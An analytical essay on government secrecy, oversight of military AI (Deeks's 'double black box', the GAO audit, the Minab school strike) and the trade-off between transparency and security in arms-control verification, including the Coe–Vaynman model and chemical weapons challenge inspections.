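In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance and little scientific training, set out to show that the design of the hydrogen bomb was no longer secret. He read encyclopedias, toured weapons plants and asked scientists leading questions. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print the result. Morland believed that secrecy discouraged people from questioning the arms race, and that people who knew how the bomb's parts fitted together could ask better questions about the factories making them.

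The government sued. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details for an informed debate. In March he barred publication, reasoning that the harm from wrongly silencing a magazine, unlike the harm from a nuclear war, could be repaired.

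Much of the case was secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances but could not tell their clients what some of the government's evidence contained. In May a researcher for the defence found a report with detailed bomb data on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as the article, and the government dropped the case before the appeal court ruled. Morland's article came out in November, followed by a correction because he had got part of the bomb's mechanism wrong.

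Warren was probably right that the public could debate the bomb without knowing how it worked, as Oppenheimer's committee had also thought. But Warren's decision relied on the government knowing which of its secrets were still secret, and it evidently did not. The lawsuit also showed foreign weapon designers that Morland's account was close to correct. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with his help, but one that had would probably keep it secret.

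### A secret inside a secret

Even people with access to classified information about an AI system may not learn why it did what it did. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has advised the White House on national security law, calls this a "double black box". The outer box is secrecy, and the inner one is the AI model, whose workings even its programmers generally cannot follow. She explains the idea in a 2025 book and a shorter Just Security essay, *The Double Black Box*.

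Suppose the army's tank-finding program marks a school bus as a missile launcher. The public would not hear about it. A senator with the right clearance could ask for the photograph and the program's confidence score, but nobody could explain the program's choice the way a human analyst could explain their own, though the analyst's explanation might be wrong or made up afterwards. Engineers can still learn a lot about a model they do not understand by running it on thousands of photographs of buses and counting the mistakes. The model's opacity is therefore less of an obstacle if somebody does this testing and shows the results to people outside the programme, but secrecy often prevents that.

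Deeks expects the usual overseers to struggle. Government lawyers will find it hard to trace the data that contractors used to train a model. Members of Congress may not know that AI contributed to an intelligence report or an accident, and so may not know what to investigate. They may also be reluctant to investigate, since both parties tend to see AI as key to beating China.

Her main remedy is a law for high-risk AI in national security, modelled on the covert action law, which requires the president to report secret operations to Congress. She would ban AI from nuclear command and control, and create a joint committee of Congress with a permanent expert staff. Within the executive branch, lawyers would be involved before an agency adopted a system, and several agencies would review the riskiest systems together. She also looks for substitutes outside the federal government, among allies,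 state governments and technology companies. They all learn things that the public doesn't, and the government needs their cooperation. Citizens could also debate civilian AI, and that debate might influence what companies build and therefore what the Pentagon can buy.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, welcomed Deeks's book but doubted some of its remedies. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) pointed out that covert action laws assume distinct events that a president can report one at a time, whereas battlefield AI may run all day in the background. Congress would have to decide which of the AI's many thousands of outputs count as events, and might lack the expertise to judge them. Deeks also wants the executive branch to explain publicly how it tests AI and keeps it lawful, but Patel thought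 such explanations might be boilerplate. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves "appropriate" undefined.

Patel was most sceptical about technology companies, which profit from selling AI to the government and often warn against regulation. Events since then partly support her. The AI company Anthropic tried to keep contract terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", labelled the company a supply chain risk, and had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other suppliers by September. The two sides are fighting in court. The company did not constrain the Pentagon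 for long, but the public learned from its refusal which uses were in dispute, which neither side had to disclose.

### How much is over-classified

Nobody has a good measurement of over-classification. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of all classified information did not need to be secret. Thomas Kean, who led the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, estimated the share at three quarters of what he had read. These figures are impressions, but nobody in a comparable position seems to think the amount is small. Officials can lose their careers for marking too little as secret but rarely face consequences for marking too much.

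The Pentagon now makes a similar complaint about its own classification procedures. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications, slow innovation and delay the release of information, which erodes public trust. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that Feinberg ordered a small trial of AI classification tools within six months. If it works, the Air Force system behind it will become the department's single official reference for original classification decisions. In an earlier notice to industry, officials described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

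AI might well do this better than tired people using old guides. Josh Wallin of CNAS told Lawrence that it could reduce mistakes in both directions, but could also make new ones faster. The same language models that could sort the backlog could also help a foreign intelligence service piece together secrets from harmless pages, so the government has more reason than before to worry about releasing ordinary records in bulk. The pilot also puts one opaque system at least partly in charge of another. If the system learns from past decisions, and those decisions were too cautious, it may repeat them.

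### Unclassified but unavailable

The Pentagon also wants to withhold more unclassified information. In June 2026 it asked Congress to let the defence secretary exempt some controlled unclassified information from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. The draft, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, would cover only information that reveals weaknesses an enemy could exploit to cause significant disruption or damage. The secretary would have to decide in writing that the public interest does not outweigh the harm, and give the reasons to anyone who asks. State and local governments holding such information would also have to keep it secret, whatever their own laws require.

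The Pentagon argues that the present rules are a patchwork, and that uniform protection would keep weaknesses from adversaries while still weighing the public's right to know. The gap is real, because in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use an exemption for personnel rules to withhold data on where it stored explosives. Such data could help a saboteur, but it could also help residents judge how far away to live. The Pentagon then repeatedly asked for a broader exemption. By 2021 Congress had rejected similar requests every year since 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Roll Call's *Pentagon renews effort to withhold more unclassified records* (2021) quotes Senator Patrick Leahy's objection that the proposal set no clear limits on what the Pentagon could hide.

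The 2026 version includes limits, but the secretary would apply all of them. The Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, points out in *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency* that the proposal lacks the limits that apply to classification, such as the ban on hiding lawbreaking and the eventual expiry of secrets. The Pentagon already took more than 260 days on average to answer complex requests in the previous year, and it granted fewer than 17 per cent of all requests in full.

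The tank-finder shows why the argument is difficult. The proposed exemption would clearly cover a report that the tank-finder fails in snow, but that is also what a taxpayer would most want to know before paying for more copies.

Until recently the public could learn some facts of this kind from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent Pentagon office that checks whether major weapons work. Its yearly reports often described faults in aircraft and missiles. In August 2026 two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, demanded an explanation after the office removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon says that cuts to the office will save money, which is a reason to employ fewer testers but does not obviously explain why finished reports were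 taken down.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a rare public account of military AI on 14 October 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. Officials told the auditors that the Defense Department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026. Most federal agencies must submit lists of their AI uses, but the department is exempt, according to other GAO work.

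The Pentagon office in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI.

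NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage, but two answers illustrate Deeks's argument. A Marine Corps respondent said that the tools for checking AI were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent complained that companies' models were not transparent about their data or algorithms. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem, but had done neither by 22 October.

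By then the parent office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, was becoming the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence". In November its redesigned website named only its head and principal deputy. Spokespeople declined to say who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for following a battlefield, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). This could be ordinary disorder during a reorganisation, and the office says its programmes will continue uninterrupted. Still, legislators need to know whom to ask about these programmes, and naming the people who manage them would give an enemy little help.

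The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has spent tens of billions of dollars buying new technology at breakneck speed. It warns that military AI without oversight and safeguards could endanger civil liberties and lives.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. President Trump publicly blamed Iran. The military opened an investigation in March, and lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed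 a separate intelligence review. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

The public has learned about the cause of the strike largely from officials who spoke to journalists. Bloomberg, citing people involved in the unreleased review, reported in September that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. The AI was in Maven, which the data company Palantir built. Some retellings put more of the blame on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the other failures in the text but not in the headline. According to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

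Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, alongside its own tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). If that is right, a model's maker may know no more about its military use than the public does, and technology companies look less useful as overseers than Deeks hoped.

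Several different mistakes would fit the published account. Maven might have suggested the school as a target, correctly passed on an entry from a target list that nobody had updated, or only sped up the work so much that no analyst had time to check. A better model would help in the first case but do little in the other two. Citizens who want to prevent a repeat need to know which mistake happened, and the review may contain the answer.

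The military can have good reasons for withholding such a report. It might show an enemy how analysts choose targets and which satellites they use, or prejudice a case against an officer. But the Pentagon has dealt with this problem before by blacking out the sensitive parts. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Less than seven months later the military published a redacted investigation of some 3,000 pages. Critics still wanted an independent inquiry, but they could at least argue about how the crew had come to attack the wrong building. By late November 2026, nearly nine months after Minab, the military had not published a comparable report on that attack.

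### People who can look on the public's behalf

Legislators with clearances can see far more than the public, and they control the funding. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) argues that the reporting rules from the secret B-2 bomber programme show how Congress can oversee such projects without exposing them. The B-2 is a fairly good example. Once its price became public in 1989, Congress debated the programme openly, and the Air Force got 21 aircraft instead of the planned 132, though the end of the Cold War was a major reason for the cut.

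The Navy's A-12 stealth aircraft shows how oversight of a secret programme can fail. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that this special access programme was sound. Within weeks the contractors admitted that it was badly late and over budget, and Cheney cancelled it the following January. Legislators could ask questions, but Cheney did not have the right answers. Legislators also cannot share what they learn with outside experts or voters. And a committee that sees everything may still favour the weapon, as McMahon's did in 1949.

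Inspectors general, who investigate their own departments, can demand documents and interview staff. In early 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) published a redacted evaluation, which found that the AI office was overdue with its policy and its plan for adopting AI, leaving people unsure who was responsible for what. Inspectors are better at checking whether officials followed the rules than at judging whether a weapon was a good idea. The defence secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must then be told. The president can also dismiss inspectors, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

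Releasing secrets after a delay does little harm to security if the delay is long enough, and officials who expect historians to read their memos may write them more carefully. But the release comes too late to affect the decision. When the 1949 advisory report became public, the United States had been making hydrogen bombs for two decades. Readers today can still understand papers from 1949, but a record of an AI recommendation may mean little to later readers unless somebody has also kept that version of the model and the data it received. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes the declassification system as already broken.

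Governments can publish summaries of secret work while the subject still matters. Patel gives the example of the court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance. The government must now review the court's important opinions for release. The published versions have gaps, but they have shown how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the court's orders. Patel proposes that agencies publish similar summaries of their high-risk AI systems, partly because writing them would require internal overseers to examine those systems closely.

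Readers cannot check a summary. In July 2016 the Obama administration announced that 473 strikes outside the main war zones since 2009 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Private groups, working from news reports and interviews, had counted several hundred. The government said it had better intelligence, which was plausible, but it did not list individual strikes, so outsiders could not tell which deaths the two sides had counted differently. In 2019 Trump dropped the requirement to publish a yearly figure.

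## Does transparency reassure rivals or expose weakness?

Governments that withhold a report from their own citizens often argue that a rival would read it too, and they worry about foreign inspectors for much the same reason. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this worry about inspectors is the main reason rivals so seldom agree to limit their weapons. People more often blame the fear of cheating, but a state can remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. Coe and Vaynman wanted to know why states refuse to do this, even when an arms race is very expensive for both sides.

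### What a deal has to achieve

The model has two states. State A worries that state B will arm, and the two also dispute something valuable, such as a border region. Each year A offers B a share of it. B accepts or refuses, and decides whether to let A's inspectors in and whether to spend money on a new weapon, which has some chance of working that year. Once the weapon exists, everybody knows about it, and A has to offer B more.

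Until then A sees only clues. If B is secretive, A relies on spies and satellites, which sometimes miss the effort. If B is transparent, A misses less but may also learn things that would help it in a fight, which can mean a war, a coup plot or an arms race. The model makes the generous assumption that A never accuses B wrongly, and Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make deals harder.

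Without a deal, B arms, as A already expects. B keeps inspectors out because anything else A learned would weaken B in a fight, not because it wants to hide the weapon programme. So in this model, A learns nothing about whether B is arming from B's refusal to admit inspectors.

A deal would save the cost of B's weapons and of A's response. For a dispute that would otherwise end in a fight, it has to meet two conditions, which use these symbols:

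- **T** is what the region is worth to both states over all future years, and **Y** is what it is worth in one year.
- **d** is how much next year counts compared with this year.
- **k** is what B spends in a year of trying to arm, and **p** is the chance that the attempt works.
- **t** is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet worked.
- **Ao** and **Bo** are what A and B would get from a fight if B had opened its doors. **Bc** is what B would get with its doors closed, and **Bn** what it would get once armed.

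The transparency condition stops B from cheating in secret:

d × [p + t × (1 − p)] × (T − Ao − Bo) ≥ d × p × (Bn − Bo) − k

The left side is the chance of detecting cheating, multiplied by everything the deal saves, which is the most A can offer B for complying. The right side is what B hopes to gain by arming, minus the cost of doing so.

The security condition stops A from exploiting what its inspectors learn:

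Y + d × Ao + d × [p × Bn + (1 − p) × Bc] − k ≤ T

State A can always attack while B is open to inspection, and B can always end inspections and start arming. The deal must give each state at least as much as it could get by taking its option, and the two states have only T to divide between them.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the conditions interact. The region is worth 10 points a year, and next year counts for 0.9 of this year, so the region's total value, T, is 100. Trying to arm takes 2 points a year from B and succeeds one year in five. In an arms race with B closed to outsiders, A would get 55 and B 40, so 5 points would be lost. If B had already armed, it would get 65. A won't let B arm, because A would then get about 53 instead of 55.

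Satellites alone catch B cheating 20 per cent of the time. B would keep its promise only if the chance of being caught were at least 44 per cent, so A needs inspectors. Suppose that with each extra 10 percentage points of detection, A also learns enough to move half a point from B to A in a fight. The table shows the results in this case and if inspections reveal twice as much.

| Leak per 10 percentage points | Chance of detection | What B risks by cheating | What cheating offers B | Least that A and B will accept (limit 100) | Deal? |
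|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 2.34 | 2.68 | 98.9 | No, B would cheat |
| 0.5 | 60% | 3.06 | 2.86 | 99.8 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 70% | 3.42 | 2.95 | 100.3 | No, unsafe for B |
| 1 | 40% | 2.34 | 2.86 | 99.8 | No, B would cheat |
| 1 | 60% | 3.06 | 3.22 | 101.6 | No, on both counts |
| 1 | 70% | 3.42 | 3.40 | 102.5 | No, unsafe for B |

With the smaller leak, any chance of detection between about 53 and 64 per cent works. With the larger leak, no level works, because B keeps its promise only above 69 per cent and the inspections are safe only below 42 per cent. The leak makes an attack more attractive to A. It also makes a new weapon more attractive to B, because B would do worse in a fight while open to inspection.

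If inspections leaked nothing, anything above 44 per cent would be enough. Coe and Vaynman prove that without a leak a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon, and monitoring never has to be perfect. But their model assumes that the two states agree on how each would fare in a fight and how quickly B could arm. Real governments often disagree about such things, as the missile gap showed, so the model is probably more useful for explaining where talks stall than for predicting which will succeed.

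How much secret information an inspection reveals depends on what else is at the site. Verifying a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium requires visits to a few large plants, while verifying a ban on assembling bombs from them might require visits to many military bases, which hold plenty of other secrets.

### Iraq, battleships and mobile missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations, which involved arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

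Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War fits the theory well. Iraq had previously hidden much of its nuclear and biological work, so spies and satellites could not reassure anyone. United Nations inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to conceal weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office guarded him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed visits almost only at sites of this kind. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

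Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off is doubtful. A 1998 US law already supported removing Saddam, and the invasion went ahead in March 2003 even though he had let inspectors back in, including to the palaces, in late 2002.

The Washington (1922) and London (1930) naval treaties limited the great powers' large warships without using inspectors. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Small violations were harder to spot (Italy and Japan both built cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit), but the British Admiralty thought a large violation would soon be discovered.

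Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. The Allies knew inspections could work, since they had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919. Britain refused to be inspected itself, because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Ministers worried about what even a friendly France would think, because France relied on a British guarantee against German attack, and an inspector's report might have shown that the guarantee was worth little.

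In 1964, during the Cold War, the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, with extensive inspections, but the Soviet Union refused. The appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* shows that American officials did not really want Soviet inspectors in their own plants either. Similar talks succeeded in 1972. By then the two governments could count launchers by satellite, though not the missiles themselves, so they limited launchers and did without inspectors.

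The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned smaller missiles that were moved on trucks, often at night, so satellites alone could not verify compliance. The Reagan administration first demanded inspections anywhere, at any time. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. After considering what those inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar, the administration settled for narrower inspections, including a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country.

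Another reason the Soviet government changed its mind was that Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, and other political leaders concluded that the generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would see the sorry state of Soviet divisions in Europe, and his colleagues overruled him. The trade-off therefore depends on who is judging it. Soviet bases and factories had much the same secrets in 1986 as in 1983, but the new leadership thought those secrets were less worth protecting.

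### Telling a weapon from its civilian cousin

Battleships, unlike bombers, were easy to limit, though both mattered greatly in war. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain such differences with two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether factories make the two versions differently, where armed forces keep the military version, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies tend to spread furthest.

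If distinguishability is low, satellites are not enough and inspectors have to look closely. If integration is high, a close look reveals a great deal about other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", because the inspections that would detect cheating are also the riskiest for states to accept.

They rated every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, 24 in all, as high or low on each scale. Some ratings changed over time, which gave 29 episodes. They then read treaties, intelligence estimates and negotiating records to see what had hindered agreement.

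| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970. States reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States reached many agreements, relying on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States accepted intrusive inspections of some activities. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. States reached one agreement, without verification. |

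The best evidence comes from technologies that moved between groups, because some other circumstances stayed the same. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts could tell what Soviet ones were for. The two governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. During the 1970s satellites were used for many more jobs, and spacecraft became able to dock with each other, so a craft that could repair a satellite could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans struggled to show that it wasn't one. Three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, though other nuclear talks succeeded in the same period.

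The ratings are still judgements, and knowing how the talks ended may influence a researcher who makes them. The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception in the dead zone, but Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because it has no proper verification. That is reasonable, though a theory that can explain both a missing treaty and a weak one is hard to refute.

### Where AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology fall

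Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and for most military uses they are probably right. The army's tank-finding program could share nearly all its code with one that counts lorries for a haulage firm. Some armed forces now use the same general-purpose models as the public, so there may be no separate military version to find. Integration is also high. In OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to affect military force, the resources behind it and how governments make decisions. An inspector who examined one model might therefore learn about all three.

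Training the largest models is a partial exception, because it takes big data centres that are hard to hide. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) focuses on this kind of development partly for that reason. A data centre's size shows how much a state could train there but not for what purpose. A limit on all large training runs, including civilian ones, would make it unnecessary to determine their purpose. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could in theory have avoided the same problem by banning all motor vehicles. The disruption to civilian life ruled that out, and it would also be the main objection to a low limit on AI.

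Biotechnology has very low distinguishability. The organisms are microscopic, a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and switching between them may be quick. Its integration is less clear. Medicine, farming and the food industry all use biotechnology, but armed forces have few uses for it outside medicine and defensive research. Chemistry has a similar mix, and states accepted chemical inspections in 1993. On disclosure alone, biotechnology looks closer to chemistry than the dead zone suggests. However, historians cited by Coe and Vaynman say the United States opposed biological inspections in the 1990s mainly to protect its defensive research. Biological and chemical weapons differ more in how easily they can be detected, because an army needs tonnes of nerve gas but can grow a germ from a small vial.

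Nanotechnology is hard to place because Vaynman and Volpe leave out technologies that only improve other weapons, which covers most of today's metal powders, coatings and sensors. If included, these would score low on distinguishability, since a powder for rocket fuel may look like one for industry, and fairly high on integration, since so many products use such materials. But states would gain little from limiting a coating, so the lack of a treaty is unsurprising. Machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule would be deep in the dead zone, because they would be tiny and might need only new instructions to switch from making medicines to making weapons. This assessment relies on speculation about how such machines would work.

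### When better sensors help

Better sensors sometimes make agreements easier. If satellites in the example caught B 45 per cent of the time instead of 20, A would need no inspectors and the leak would not matter. But Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that some improvements make agreements harder. She asks whether a sensor works from outside the country it monitors, whether its owner can prove what it does and does not record, and whether the same technology helps a state to hide things.

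Small commercial satellites watch from outside, and a government that accuses a rival of cheating can show their pictures without revealing secrets about its own spy satellites. They also make inspections less risky, because a base that anyone can see online is no longer secret. States can study the pictures to improve their decoys, but Vaynman still expects small satellites to make agreements more likely.

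Drones are useful for watching from a distance but would be difficult to use for on-site inspections. An inspected state can choose where to put a fixed camera and limit its field of view. But it would have trouble proving that a visiting drone had kept to its route, and the drone's owner would not want to hand over the software for checking.

Vaynman is most pessimistic about AI. An army that knows what a human analyst can spot in a photograph knows roughly what to cover up. But it can't be sure what an AI system could infer by combining that photograph with thousands of other pieces of information, so releasing any detail seems more dangerous. AI can also produce fake pictures, which take time to expose. Her complaint that AI often fails on unfamiliar images is somewhat weaker now than in 2021, but more capable systems add to the worry that harmless-looking information could reveal secrets.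 She suggests that rivals build inspection tools together, so that each knows what the tools can do.

3D printing could make arms control harder or easier to verify. A state could print banned parts in a small workshop, but it could also show inspectors the digital files to prove what it had made.

Vaynman assumes that monitoring a state from outside its borders adds no danger, because a rival would do it anyway. This is mostly right, but treaties can change what the watched state may do in response. If AI can search satellite images for every launcher, a state that protects its missiles by hiding them would give up more by accepting a ban on concealment today than it would have in 1972, when such a ban was agreed.

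### Other reasons why talks fail

The evidence comes from few cases, and the causes are hard to separate. Coe and Vaynman credit the 1972 missile agreement mainly to better satellites. In a paper with Volpe, Vaynman puts more weight on a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 the missiles were in silos and American analysts could easily tell them apart. Both changes probably helped, but one agreement is not enough to tell which mattered more.

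The selection of cases is also a problem. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ widely in period and weapon, but talks that never began leave few records, and Soviet records are thinner than American ones. Surveys of treaties leave out the failures. AMC Insights (2026) compared how strictly arms control agreements check compliance and found that strictness is only partly linked to how dangerous the weapons are. The trade-off could explain this if states sometimes avoid close inspection of the most dangerous weapons because it would reveal too much, but ordinary bargaining could also explain it.

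The main rival explanation is domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mostly argue about how much monitoring is enough, so a president could satisfy the hawks with stricter inspections if these posed no security risk. But some hawks oppose any deal. Coe and Vaynman also report in their appendix that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would have rejected itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame. A government can demand inspections to block a treaty, and another can cite the fear of spies as an excuse to refuse them.

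Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks that monitoring becomes the obstacle only once both sides want a deal, and he sees little sign that today's great powers want one. None has recently had a scare like the Cuban missile crisis, and each fears that looking eager would invite demands for political concessions. According to War on the Rocks, AI rivals may also lack the rough equality that supported some nuclear treaties, if one country hopes to win a lasting monopoly.

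The end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, gives both explanations some support. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). The two governments had carried out more than 300 inspections under it, so they had once found the risk acceptable, and the main change since then was in their relations. But when President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. The complaint was convenient for him, but the war had also made the same inspections more dangerous for Russia.

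## Inspecting nuclear and chemical sites without exposing their secrets

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal can fail because inspectors learn too much beyond what they came to check. Negotiators have tried to limit this by giving inspectors a narrow question, such as whether a building contains nerve gas, and letting the host hide everything else.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the most detailed rules of this kind. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites declared by member states. They also watched those states destroy their declared stockpiles. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. A state that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection of any place it names, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

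### Covering up everything but the answer

Challenge inspections use managed access, rules that let the host shield unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. Suppose a state suspects its neighbour of filling shells with nerve gas at a base where the neighbour's army also tests its tank-finding software. The table gives the timetable from the treaty text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

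| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The host learns which site they want to see |
| Within 12 hours of landing | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site, or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The host brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| Within 108 hours | The inspectors get inside |
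| Up to 84 hours after that | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

If the host proposes its own boundary, it must enclose the whole of the accuser's. The two sides can negotiate the boundary at the site for up to 72 hours. If they still disagree, the host's boundary is used. This gains the host little, because it must still give access to the area inside the accuser's boundary.

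The host can have about five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. During that time, inspectors can photograph the exits and check departing lorries, but not people or private cars, so an officer could leave with papers or a small flask. Traces of nerve gas are harder to remove, and inspectors can take samples of soil, air and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary while they wait. In 1992 investigators collected soil from a Kurdish village that Iraq had bombed four years earlier, and British chemists still found what was left of the sarin.

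Once the inspectors are inside, the host may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. This doesn't hinder the inspectors at this base, because they don't need to see the tank-finding software. The host may also limit the chemical analysis to checking whether the samples contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or the substances these break down into. The inspectors would then learn nothing about a secret coating from a sample taken in the paint shop.

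The host can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings instead of entering all of them. If the base has 20 buildings and they pick five at random, they see nothing in the other 15 but still have a 25 per cent chance of finding nerve gas hidden in one building, or 45 per cent if it is hidden in two.

The host may use these measures to protect national security but not to conceal a violation. If it covers an object or keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show in another way that what it is hiding is not part of a violation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors cannot force the host to give them more access. They report on how far it cooperated, and governments decide whether a locked room was suspicious.

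### Why nobody has asked for one

By July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organisation still trains for one, but many of its 193 members are not ready to receive one. At the end of May 2025, 51 had not said where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

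Asking for an inspection is risky for the accuser. It must supply the information behind its suspicion, which might give away its sources. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host used its five days to hide the evidence, the accuser will look foolish even if the host is guilty, and the host will appear innocent. The host might also retaliate by demanding to inspect the accuser.

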